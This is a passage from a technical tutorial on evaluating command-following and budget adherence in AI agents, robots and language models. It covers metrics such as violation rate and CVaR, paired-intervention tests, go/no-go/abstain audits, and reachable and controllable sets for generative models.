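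A skill score can also be low when the correlation is high. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects, the best model had a median correlation above 0.9 with the requested number, on both the linear and the rank measure, but its median MAE was 3.52 objects. Always drawing 10 objects would give an MAE of 5.24, so the skill is only about 0.33. The MAE is more useful than the correlation to someone who needs an exact number of objects.

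Hit rates most need a baseline when some commands are common. If 60 percent of test requests ask for about 50, the agent that always scores 50 has a hit rate of at least 60 percent. A wide tolerance also raises this agent's hit rate. With a tolerance of 20 points instead of 5, it hits three of the seven evenly spaced targets, while the agent with the offset still hits none.

### Going over a budget and leaving it unused

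Signed bias and MAE don't suit budgets, because spending less than the limit is not an error. If $C_i$ is the cost of run $i$ and $d$ is the budget, the *violation rate* is the share of runs with $C_i > d$. Two averages describe the amounts:

$$\text{mean excess} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, C_i - d) \qquad\quad \text{unused allowance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, d - C_i)$$

The violation rate counts a one-cent budget overrun the same as a thousand-dollar one, while the mean excess measures how large the overruns are. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested a spending limit for language-model agents, using a gateway that learns the cost of a model call only after the call returns and blocks the next call once the limit is crossed. The average overrun equaled the cost of the call that crossed the limit. An agent behind this gateway may exceed its budget in most runs, but never by more than the cost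 of one call.

The mean excess can hide a few disastrous runs, so a safety test should also report the worst cases. One measure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst runs, such as the worst 10 percent. It is steadier than the single worst run, which tends to get worse as the tester adds runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, estimate CVaR by running each agent for 100 episodes and averaging the ten worst.

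In their example, an agent with a budget of 25 has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within budget, but its violation rate is 10 percent, its mean excess is 7.5, its unused allowance is 22.5 and its CVaR is 100. An agent with a cost of 10 in every episode would have the same average but no violations, an unused allowance of 15 and a CVaR of 10.

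The averages are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{mean cost} - d = \text{mean excess} - \text{unused allowance}$$

For the first agent, 10 − 25 = 7.5 − 22.5. When a tester reports only the average cost, low-cost runs offset high-cost ones.

Trained agents can also stay within a budget on average while far exceeding it in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard training methods on simulated navigation tasks, all with a cost budget of 25. On one task, the agents from one method had an average cost of 19, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across three tasks, the cost in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget for every method. The exact multiples are uncertain because each estimate is based on ten episodes and often only three training runs, but the gap is much too large to be noise.

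A system that does nothing gets a perfect score on all of these measures except unused allowance. The agents with the average cost of 19 earned a return of 2.9, while three other methods earned about 25. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests language-model agents on chip design, reports a more extreme case. Llama 4 Maverick used almost no tokens and met none of its eight objectives, which suggests that it gave up early. Low token use is not always a bad sign, though. In the same test, Anthropic's Opus met most of its objectives with fewer tokens than the company's two other models used.

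Testers should report a budget score alongside a measure of how well the system did its task, and they should compare several budgets. An agent with a cost of 10 under budgets of 25, 50 and 100 stays within all of them, but the unused amount grows from 15 to 40 to 90. Either the agent has no use for a larger budget, or it ignores the budget. The second explanation is more likely if using more of the budget could have improved its return.

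### Limits on the average and limits on each run

Before choosing among these scores, the tester has to know what the budget was supposed to limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven kinds of safety constraint. One limits the expected total cost, and a much stricter one requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1. Between the two is a limit on the probability of going over. For a budget $d$ and a small probability $\delta$, the three are

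$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d \qquad\qquad P(C > d) \le \delta \qquad\qquad P(C \le d) = 1$$

An average limit is reasonable when runs share one budget. If a company gives an agent 100 dollars a day for 100 tasks, money left over from one task can pay for another. An average limit makes no sense for an electric car's battery, an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each trip has to use less energy than the battery holds, and using less on other trips doesn't make up for one that drains it.

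A limit on average cost only loosely constrains single runs. If costs can't be negative and the average is at most 25, up to a quarter of runs can still cost 100 or more. Nearly every run can also go slightly over the limit. For example, if 99 percent of runs cost 25.2 and the rest cost nothing, the average is just under 25.

Training an agent to maximize reward under an average limit won't necessarily keep each run within that limit either. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy environment where an agent can keep going left, earning a point and doing a unit of damage each time, or stop. With an average damage limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is then 5, but the chance of going left at least six times is $(5/6)^6$, so about a third of episodes exceed the limit. An agent that went left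 five times and then stopped would earn the same average return without ever exceeding the limit.

A language model can also meet a limit on average harm while giving many unsafe responses. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human judgments, uses one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that Safe RLHF limits the expected harm score over prompts and responses, while some later methods limit the probability of harm instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) shows why that change may be necessary. It describes a model whose average harm score was below the threshold even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe, because very harmless answers to some users offset harmful answers to others.

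A limit on CVaR is stricter than a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. If the worst 10 percent of runs average no more than the budget, then at most 10 percent of runs can exceed it. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this implication to relate the two limits. But a single run can still go far over the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent passes if 99 runs use nothing and one uses 250, because the ten worst runs average 25.

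An average can control the probability of a violation if the designer picks the right thing to average. Suppose the cost is 1 for every time step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. A run with any violation costs at least 1, so the share of runs with a violation can't be larger than the average cost:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per run means that at most 1 percent of runs contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this kind for humanoid and flying robots. Limiting the average is still not equivalent to limiting the share of runs with a violation. A robot that gets stuck in an unsafe area for 50 steps once in a thousand runs averages 0.05 unsafe steps per run, which exceeds the 0.01 limit, although only 0.1 percent of its runs contain a violation.

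### Several properties at once

Chang and colleagues score side effects along with errors in the requested property. They treat each text as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each property. Let $\mathbf{z}_0$ be the source text, $\mathbf{z}^*$ the target and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the output. The total error is the distance $\|\hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}^*\|$ between the output and the target.

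This distance mixes the two kinds of failure. To separate them, write the requested change as $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0$ and the actual change as $\mathbf{m} = \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0$. The error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{r}$, and it splits into a part $\mathbf{e}_{\parallel}$ along the requested change and a part $\mathbf{e}_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. Dividing each part by the size of a change gives the two scores:

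$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|\mathbf{e}_{\parallel}\|}{\|\mathbf{r}\|} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|\mathbf{e}_{\perp}\|}{\|\mathbf{m}\|}$$

Despite its name, a high orthogonality is bad, because it means that much of the change was a side effect.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both.

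- The requested change is (0.4, 0) and the actual change is (0.3, 0.3), so the error is (−0.1, 0.3), with a length of $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.09} = 0.316$.
- Along the requested direction, the text falls short by 0.1 of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25.
- At right angles to it, formality rose by 0.3. The whole change has a length of 0.424, so the orthogonality is 0.3/0.424, or 0.71.

The source text is only 0.4 from the target, so by total distance the rewrite is not much better than no rewrite, even though it made three quarters of the requested change. Returning the source unchanged is the natural baseline here, and its error equals the size of the requested change. Chang and colleagues instead report a baseline that picks random levels for all four of their properties, which gives an error of 0.770.

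Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change, which is 45 degrees in the example. A change in a random direction has an average orthogonality of 0.64 with two properties and 0.85 with four, so scores from tests with different numbers of properties are not comparable. Orthogonality also doesn't measure how large the side effect is. If a model leaves difficulty alone and raises formality by 0.01, its orthogonality is 1, the worst possible score, although hardly any reader would notice the change. If it goes in exactly the wrong direction, making the text easier instead of harder, its orthogonality is 0, the best possible score.

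The distance also depends on how each property is scaled. In this study, 0.3 on the length scale is about 430 words, and the distance counts that the same as 0.3 on the formality scale. Side effects on properties the tester didn't measure go undetected.

An output that copies the source text unchanged has no side effects, so it gets the best possible orthogonality, but its miscalibration is 1. The small model that Chang and colleagues studied in most detail did this for 135 of 1,024 prompts before any extra training. When they trained it to reduce orthogonality alone, average orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Training on miscalibration alone lowered miscalibration to 0.542 but raised orthogonality to 0.366. Training on the total distance lowered miscalibration further, to 0.294, and orthogonality barely changed, at 0.160.

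## Checking that the command caused the behavior

A score no better than that of a baseline that ignores the command is a first warning that the system might have done the same thing under a different command. To find out whether a particular command has an effect, the tester has to change it and see whether the system's behavior changes.

The success rate of a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can be misleading, because the robot may be able to complete the task without them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot-control model on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, but gave it only camera images and no instructions. On three of the four groups of tasks, it succeeded 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 percent with instructions. Each scene in these groups goes with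 only one task, so the image is enough to work out what to do. In the fourth group, the same scene allows several tasks, and the success rate was 9.8 percent without instructions and 97.4 percent with them.

A robot trained only on scenes of the one-task kind has no reason to learn to use instructions. Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

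Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ the image. The left side is the information that the action provides about the instruction beyond what the image provides. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too, and a model can't learn to follow instructions from the data.

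Finding the command inside the network doesn't show that it caused the behavior either. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a simple classifier identified the category of prompt that each of several robot models had received from the model's internal activations. It was over 99 percent accurate, even though the prompt had little effect on what the robots did.

### Changing only the command

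A *paired intervention* is two runs from the same starting state that differ only in the command. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the system. Training stops, and the tester removes any other program that chooses or adjusts commands.
2. Restore the same starting state for both runs, including whatever the system remembers.
3. Give one run a reference command and the other the command under test, and change nothing else.
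4. Measure a physical quantity, such as distance moved or units built, instead of the success criterion from training.
5. Subtract one result from the other, average over many starting states, and report the average with an interval.

If $y_i(c)$ is the measured quantity in starting state $i$ under command $c$, the estimated effect of replacing the reference command $c_0$ with $c_1$ is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i(c_1) - y_i(c_0) \,\big]$$

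A simulator's reset function may not restore the full state. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, the reset put the walking robot back in place but did not restore the record of recent observations and actions that its controller uses. The paper solved this by restarting each episode from the beginning and replaying every command up to the moment of the test, after which the robot's observations matched the originals exactly. Running the same command twice from the restored state is also a useful check, because a difference may point to a faulty reset.

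The command used for comparison should usually be another valid one, because a blank command may be unlike anything in the system's training data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested three models with an empty prompt on one group of LIBERO tasks. One still succeeded 96.0 percent of the time, while the second model's success rate fell from 91.0 to 31.6 percent and the third's fell from 89.2 percent to zero. The third model's drop doesn't prove that it follows instructions, since an empty prompt may simply break it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing the instruction with one for another task that is possible in the same scene. In an experiment with 21,350 episodes, the robot policy it tested ignored the instruction wherever the layout of the scene predicted the task.

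A result also holds only for the commands that the tester compared. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated robot arm in 100 fixed scenes with several objects within reach. The arm reached the named object in 74 percent of scenes under the original instruction and in 72 percent when the instruction named a different object. But it still picked something up in 64 percent of scenes when the instruction was empty, and in 66 percent when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. The instruction therefore had much more effect on which object the arm chose than on whether it grasped anything. Someone who needs the arm to hold still on command would have to test that separately.

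### Sixteen commands in a strategy game

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* contains the most detailed test of this kind. Its agent, which appeared earlier as an example of success without an effect, plays MicroRTS, a game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and fight. The agent always has four commands at once, one each for its economy, army composition, army posture and use of workers. A second program, the strategist, picks them from a list of sixteen.

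Each command has a success criterion. For example, HEAVY succeeds if the agent produces at least three new military units and at least 75 percent of them are of the heavy type. During training, a command gained weight when its success rate was below the 80 percent target and lost weight when the rate was above it. The success rates of all sixteen commands ended near or above the target.

The researchers then froze the agent and removed the strategist. Every game opened with the same four commands. Once the agent had a base, a barracks, four workers and a military unit, they gave it either a set of reference commands or the same set with one command replaced. They planned eight games for each of six settings against each of three opponents. Ten games ended or stalled too early, which left 134. The table shows the results, mostly from the first 300 time steps after the change. Army position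 runs from 0 at the agent's own base to 1 at the enemy's.

| Command | Measured quantity | Success rate in training | With reference command | With tested command | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | New workers | 82% | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) |
| HEAVY | Heavy share of new army | 75% | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
| RANGED | Ranged share of new army | 80% | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
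| OFFENSE | Army position | 79% | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.006) |
| HARASS | Share of workers in enemy half | 79% | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to 0.023) |

The two army-composition commands changed behavior completely. Every new military unit was heavy under HEAVY, and none was under the reference command. OFFENSE did not move the army forward, and HARASS did not send workers toward the enemy. The intervals for these two commands exclude any effect larger than 0.07 in either direction, which is much stronger evidence than finding no effect in a small sample.

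HEAVY had the lowest success rate of all sixteen commands. The success criteria were no more informative in the test games. HEAVY met its criterion in 14 of 20 games and HARASS in 15 of 22, although HEAVY controlled the whole army and HARASS had no measurable effect. HEAVY missed its criterion in some games only because the agent won or lost before the time window closed.

Obeying the command also affected whether the agent won. Against one scripted opponent, it won all eight games with light units and lost all eight when the researchers switched it to heavy ones.

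The researchers give three reasons why the success rates did not reveal the problem. One is that a rate depends on when the strategist issues the command. The strategist could issue OFFENSE only when the agent had an army, and mostly did so when the criterion was easy to meet. In mid-game positions that the researchers built with six military units, the agent met the criterion in all eight windows under OFFENSE, but it advanced just as far under every other posture command. Early in the game against one opponent, it met the criterion in none of eight windows.

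Default behavior accounts for other high rates. DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY, which keeps workers on economic tasks, describe what the agent does anyway when it plays to win. HARASS requires only that some worker stay in the enemy's half for a while, which often happened without the command.

The remaining reason is a feedback loop in training. Choosing a command that has no effect leads to a win exactly as often as choosing the default, so the strategist has little reason to choose it. Late in training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3 percent of the strategist's plans against one opponent. So few attempts produced little evidence of the problem. The researchers propose using paired interventions to calculate the success rates used in training, so that a command gets credit only for what it changes.

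The network's design probably made the composition commands easier to follow. The part that chooses between light, heavy and ranged units receives only the command as input, and the designers added a fixed bonus for the requested type. Posture commands have no such shortcut, so the agent had to learn what OFFENSE means for every unit on the map.

The test covers only one trained agent, and another training run might produce an agent that obeys OFFENSE. The pairs matched exactly against only one of the three opponents, where all 40 had identical histories up to the change. The other two opponents behave randomly from the start, and only 1 of 67 pairs against them began from the same state. Still, the contrast between the composition and posture commands is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

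### Searching longer without using the budget

A budget creates a similar problem, because a larger one usually lets the system run for longer. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore a home and find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as they can within a set number of actions. The prompt includes the number of actions remaining. A robot that ignored this number would still find more chairs in 2,000 actions than in 150, just by walking around for longer.

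The researchers had reason to doubt that robot models use sentences that state a limit. In a pilot with an existing model, NaVILA, a shorter limit sometimes led to more actions than a longer one. They therefore trained another model, Uni-NaVid, on demonstrations by a planning program that chose rooms based on the budget.

The trained model found 31.6 percent of the reachable objects with 150 actions and 72.7 percent with 2,000. As a control, Meher and colleagues trained a copy on the same demonstrations with every countdown deleted. The copy found 28.5 percent with 150 actions and 63.5 percent with 2,000. The trained model's 41-point rise is therefore not strong evidence that it uses its budget, because the copy rose by 35 points without seeing a countdown in training.

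At the four budgets tested, training with the countdown added 3.1, 6.4, 5.0 and 9.2 points. Each average has a margin of error of about 7 points. Both models ran on the same 100 episodes, so an interval on the paired differences would better show whether these gains are real. Even if they are, the control would show only that countdowns help in training. A model could learn better search habits from them without using the number at run time.

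The countdown interventions directly test whether the robot uses the stated budget at run time. The researchers kept the scene, starting position and model fixed, turned off randomness in the output, and changed only the stated budget, from 150 to 2,000 actions. In all six pairs of runs, the routes split after 2 to 11 actions, long before 150 actions were up, so extra running time cannot explain the difference. When the researchers repeated a run with the same budget, the robot took exactly the same actions. Six changes in six independent pairs give a 95 percent lower bound of about 61 percent on how often the budget changes the route.

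A changed route is weaker evidence than a sensible one, because a single different turn early on can lead the robot into another room, and any change to the text might sometimes cause such a turn. Comparing stated budgets of 2,000 and 1,999 would show how much a trivial change matters. In every pair, the robot found more objects with the larger budget, for example 8 instead of 2 and 12 instead of 3, but it also had more actions in which to find them.

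It is fairer to compare both runs after the same number of actions. A robot that uses its budget well should score more early on with a small budget, when it collects what is nearby, than with a large one, when it may travel to a distant room. The planner's demonstrations showed this pattern, with the 150-action runs leading by up to 7 points for about the first 131 steps. The model was taught by this planner but may not have learned the same trade-off.

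Some evidence suggests that the trained model learned only part of how the planner responds to the budget. In 84 pairs of situations where the planner's first action depended on the budget, the model got both actions right about as often as chance would predict. The stated budget seems to affect the model's route over many steps more reliably than it affects the first action.

### Go, no-go or abstain

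Even when a command has a clear effect, adjusting it to the situation may not be worthwhile. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* tests this for walking robots. Engineers sometimes add an *adapter*, a learned program that changes the robot's speed and turning commands to save energy. If the robot then uses less energy, the saving may come from slowing down at the right moments or just from slowing down more often.

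To separate these explanations, the audit compares the adapter with a random mixture that issues each command as often as the adapter does but ignores the situation. Suppose half the ground is flat and half is rough. The normal command uses 100 joules per stretch everywhere, and the slow command uses 80 on flat ground and 100 on rough ground. An adapter that slows down only on flat ground averages 90 joules, while a mixture that slows down at random half the time averages 95. The adapter therefore saves 10 joules compared with always using the normal command, and 5 of those come from choosing the right moments to slow down.

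But a robot that always used the slow command would also average 90 joules, so the adapter would be unnecessary. The audit therefore requires two gains:

$$H_{\text{alloc}} = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{adapter}}}{W_{\text{mixture}}} \qquad\qquad H_{\text{dep}} = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{adapter}}}{W_{\text{fixed}}}$$

$W$ is the average mechanical work, and "fixed" means the best single command, chosen on separate data to avoid overstating its performance. In the example, $H_{\text{alloc}}$ is 5.3 percent and $H_{\text{dep}}$ is zero. The audit also counts violations, which are cases where the adapter's choice made the robot fail when it would otherwise have succeeded, or take more than 10 percent longer.

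Each quantity has a 95 percent interval. The verdict depends on thresholds set in advance, which here were a 1 percent gain on both comparisons and a 5 percent violation rate.

- The verdict is *go* if both gain intervals lie entirely above 1 percent and the violation interval doesn't extend above 5 percent.
- It is *no-go* if either gain interval lies entirely below 1 percent, or the violation interval lies entirely above 5 percent.
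- In every other case the audit *abstains*.

The audit covered situations that a four-legged robot, the Go2, reached under three controllers and that a humanoid, the H1, reached under one. The "direct" controller is a simple rule that steers toward the target, "VGCC" adjusts the command when a model predicts a saving, and the "planner" plans four steps ahead.

| Robot and controller | Gain over best fixed command | Gain over random mixture | Violations | Verdict |
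|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, direct | 0.60% (−0.18 to 1.22) | 0.53% (−0.30 to 0.78) | 2.08% (0.83 to 5.49) | No-go |
| Go2, VGCC | 1.34% (0.63 to 2.03) | 0.82% (0.09 to 1.28) | 3.96% (1.78 to 6.25) | Abstain |
| Go2, planner | 0.70% (−0.08 to 1.73) | 0.64% (−0.07 to 1.20) | 3.33% (1.19 to 5.73) | Abstain |
| H1, direct | −0.35% (−0.81 to 0.71) | 0.12% (−0.19 to 0.67) | 1.67% (0.00 to 2.68) | No-go |

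A "go" result would have justified using the adapter on that robot in similar situations. None of the four cases produced one, but the same procedure did return a "go" on artificial data with a large, predictable saving, so the rule is strict but can be satisfied.

A no-go is a reason to drop this adapter with this set of commands, but it doesn't rule out a better one. In an earlier analysis of the Go2, picking the best of three speeds in each situation with hindsight saved 5.2 percent of the work, while a learned selector gained only 0.55 percent over its random mixture. Savings were possible, but the selector couldn't predict where.

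Abstaining means that the data supports neither conclusion, so nobody should cite the test as proof that the adapter is useless. More data may not help. For VGCC, the test used 20 independent groups of runs, and about 97 would settle the violation rate if the estimate stayed the same. But a go also requires the lower end of the interval for the gain over the mixture to be above 1 percent. The estimated gain is 0.82 percent, and narrowing the interval around that estimate can't raise its lower end above 1. A go would require a better adapter, other commands or a different setting.

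The same three verdicts are useful for a single command. Suppose a tester decides in advance that OFFENSE must move the army forward by at least 0.1 of the distance between the bases. The interval in the strategy game ends at 0.006, below that threshold, so the verdict is no-go. If a smaller test had given an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, which includes the threshold, the tester should abstain. Without the option to abstain, people tend to read "no significant effect" as "no effect", or to trust a safety command because no test has shown that it fails.

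### When the tester cannot restore the state

An exact restart is rarely possible with physical robots, live opponents or agents that work on changing websites. Evaluators usually assign commands at random instead, so that the situations are similar on average under each command. This still shows whether the command caused the behavior, but it takes more runs because the situations also differ by chance.

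Sharing random seeds between the two conditions can recover some of the benefit of pairing. If results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ under both commands and a correlation of $\rho$ within pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, the tester needs only a fifth as many runs as with independent seeds, but at $\rho = 0$ sharing seeds doesn't reduce the number needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same pattern in an economic simulation, where shared seeds helped to the extent that they made outcomes under the two conditions rise and fall together. A tester can estimate $\rho$ from a small pilot before relying on shared seeds.

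With language-model agents, another difficulty is that adding a command also adds text, which may change behavior whatever it says. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) addresses this with a placebo. In its experiment on coding agents, an outside program enforces the same spending cap in the conditions being compared. Some agents get a sentence announcing the cap, and others get a neutral sentence of the same length, so a difference between these two groups has to come from what the sentence says. Such an experiment needs many runs because an agent's token use on the same task can vary up to thirtyfold, according to the paper.

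Sometimes the tester has only records of past use, which can be badly misleading because operators choose commands to suit the situation. Suppose a walking robot's speed command has no effect, and the robot always moves at 1.0 meters per second on flat ground and 0.5 on rough ground. Operators ask for "slow" 90 percent of the time on rough ground and 10 percent of the time on flat ground, and "fast" otherwise. If the ground is half flat and half rough, the records show an average speed of 0.55 after "slow" and 0.95 after "fast", so the robot appears to obey.

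The tester can correct for this by comparing runs on the same kind of ground, or by weighting each run by the inverse of the probability that operators would give that command on that ground. Both methods give 0.75 for each command in this example. They work only if the records include everything that influenced both the operators' choices and the robot's behavior. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) uses historical data to address the adapter question, testing whether choices tailored to each case would do better than the best single choice for all cases. No method can determine from the records how the robot would have responded to a command that operators never gave. If nobody asked for "fast" on rough ground, the tester has to run that experiment or abstain.

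## Testing at the edge of what is possible

Suppose an operator tells a game-playing agent to score 90 points on a certain map, and it keeps scoring about 60. Maybe no player could score 90 there. Maybe 90 is possible, but the training data contained hardly any games like that. Or maybe the agent can score 90 but rarely does so on command. The tracking error is about −30 points in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the operator has to change the command, in the second the agent needs more examples of such games, and in the third it needs to get better at following the command.

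The *feasible set* contains the commands that some behavior could satisfy in a given situation. Failing to satisfy a command outside this set isn't disobedience, but how the system responds still matters, because people often give impossible commands without knowing it.

### Finding the cause of a miss

Evidence that a command is feasible can come from outside the system under test. In a small environment, an exact solver can check every course of action. In the toy environment from earlier, one action earns 2 points and leads to a forced loss of 1 point, and the other earns 1 point and ends the episode. The only feasible commands from the start are 1 point in one step, 2 points in one step, and 1 point in two steps. No single run can earn 2 points in two steps, or 1.5 points in one step, even though 1.5 lies between two feasible targets. But an agent that picked randomly between the two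 actions could average 1.5 points in the first step, so feasibility also depends on whether the target applies to each run or to the average.

Larger environments rarely have an exact solver, so the tester has to use the best known policy, such as an expert player or an agent trained only to maximize its score. If an expert scores exactly 90 on the map, 90 is feasible. If the best known player scores only 85, the tester still doesn't know whether 90 is feasible, because a better player may exist.

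For budgets, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give a formal definition. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$:

$$V_C^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count a little less. A budget $\delta$ is feasible from state $s$ if $V_C^*(s) \le \delta$, where $V_C^*(s)$ is the lowest expected discounted cost any policy can achieve from $s$. If a delivery robot's most careful policy averages 1.5 collisions from a crowded loading bay, a budget of 2 is feasible there and a budget of 1 is not, although 1 may be more than enough in an empty corridor. A limit that must hold on every run, rather than on average, needs a separate calculation.

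Brahmanage and Kumar estimate the lowest cost from recorded data, such as ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. Their method avoids evaluating actions that don't appear in the records. If no recorded ship took the safest route, the estimate may be too high, which would make a feasible budget look infeasible.

Whether a model can follow a set of written rules depends partly on whether the rules contradict each other. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds. A program first rejected conflicting combinations, which made up about 32 percent of random combinations of four rules and about 98 percent of random combinations of twelve. Without this check, most prompts with twelve random rules would be impossible to satisfy, and the models would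 be marked as failing them.

If the command is feasible, the tester next checks data coverage by counting the training examples whose achieved value is close to the command and whose starting state resembles the one in the test. For example, two hundred games with scores near 90 on easy maps may not help the agent score 90 on a hard map. For agents that take a desired return, the known error guarantees also weaken as this coverage shrinks. A low count suggests that missing data caused the error but doesn't prove it, since networks can sometimes fill gaps. The tester can get more direct evidence by retraining the agent, either with added examples near 90 to see whether the error shrinks, or without the examples around a command it obeys to see whether the error grows.

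Nobody outside the developer can do this for a commercial language model. A partial substitute is to put worked examples in the prompt, but if performance improves, the tester can't tell whether the examples added something missing from the training data or just made the request clearer.

Repeated sampling tests whether the system can already produce the behavior. If the agent scores 90 in 1 percent of its runs, the tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such game. Sampling can also serve as a remedy. Chang and colleagues tried best-of-128 sampling on text rewriting, which generates 128 outputs and keeps the one closest to the target. The tester should also sample under other commands. An agent that never scores 90 on the command "90" but does so on the command "120" has the ability but maps commands to scores on the wrong scale.

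A rare hit can also be luck, so hits should be more common under the matching command than under others.

### Placing commands near the boundary

A tester who knows one feasible command and one infeasible one can find the boundary between them by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a summary must include ten facts, and an editor finds that 40 words are too few and 200 are enough. The editor tries 120 words, then 80 or 160 depending on the result, and after five attempts has narrowed the boundary to a 5-word range. This method works for maximums because any limit above a feasible one is also feasible, but it can fail for targets, whose feasible values may have gaps like the one at 1.5 points.

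Evenly spaced word limits include few tests near the shortest feasible length. If that length is 80 words, limits of 50, 100, 150 and so on include only one impossible limit and none within 15 words of the boundary. Adding limits of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 shows whether the model starts to fail while the limit is still feasible. This is likely, because few texts satisfy a limit that is only just feasible, and the training data may contain none of them.

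The boundary also depends on the starting state. Suppose the highest possible score is 60 on one map and 100 on another, and a perfectly obedient agent is told to score 80 on both. It scores 60 and 80, for an average of 70, and looks partly disobedient. To avoid this, the tester can work out the boundary separately for each starting state and plot the error against the command's distance from that boundary.

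The ends of a scale deserve the same attention even when every value on it is possible. In three dialogues from Cheng and colleagues, a program asked Qwen3-4B for a story with a given formality score out of 100. When the targets were 25.65 and 76.19, the model's second attempts scored 25.24 and 76.31. When the target was 96.31, every attempt scored above 99.6, despite feedback that the text was too formal. Three dialogues are too few to establish a pattern, and the study's tolerance of 10 points would count all three as hits. A tester who cared about the difference between very formal and extremely formal would need a smaller tolerance.

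### GenCtrl's reachable and controllable sets

No solver exists for most generative models, and the tester can only send prompts and look at the results. Cheng and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It works with any model whose output a readout can measure on a bounded scale.

A conversation begins in a start state $x_0$, which is some opening text. The user then sends inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and after $t$ turns the readout gives a value $y_t$. The *reachable set* contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from that start:

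$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t = y \,\}$$

The *controllable set* contains the values that are reachable from every start state, which makes it the intersection of all the reachable sets. A single unusual start state could leave it empty, so the researchers use a softer version, the $\alpha$-controllable set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this set contains the values that at least 90 percent of start states can reach.

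Two more simplifications make the sets measurable. The tester divides a continuous score into $N$ bins and counts a bin as reachable only if at least a share $p$ of the outputs from randomly drawn inputs land in it. An output counts even if it misses the requested score, so a text with a formality of 0.8 is evidence that 0.8 is reachable even if the request was for 0.2.

The first theorem gives the number of runs needed per start state. If a bin has probability at least $p$, then $m$ independent runs all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to an allowed error $\delta_R$ and solving for $m$ gives

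$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

The second theorem gives the number of start states. The tester draws $k$ of them at random, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all $k$ estimates. A bin that fewer than $1-\alpha$ of start states can reach should survive this with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. Each bin that survives wrongly counts as an error in proportion to the share of start states that can reach it. To keep this error below $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta_C$, the tester needs

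$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\, \delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$, because all $k$ reachable sets have to be right at once.

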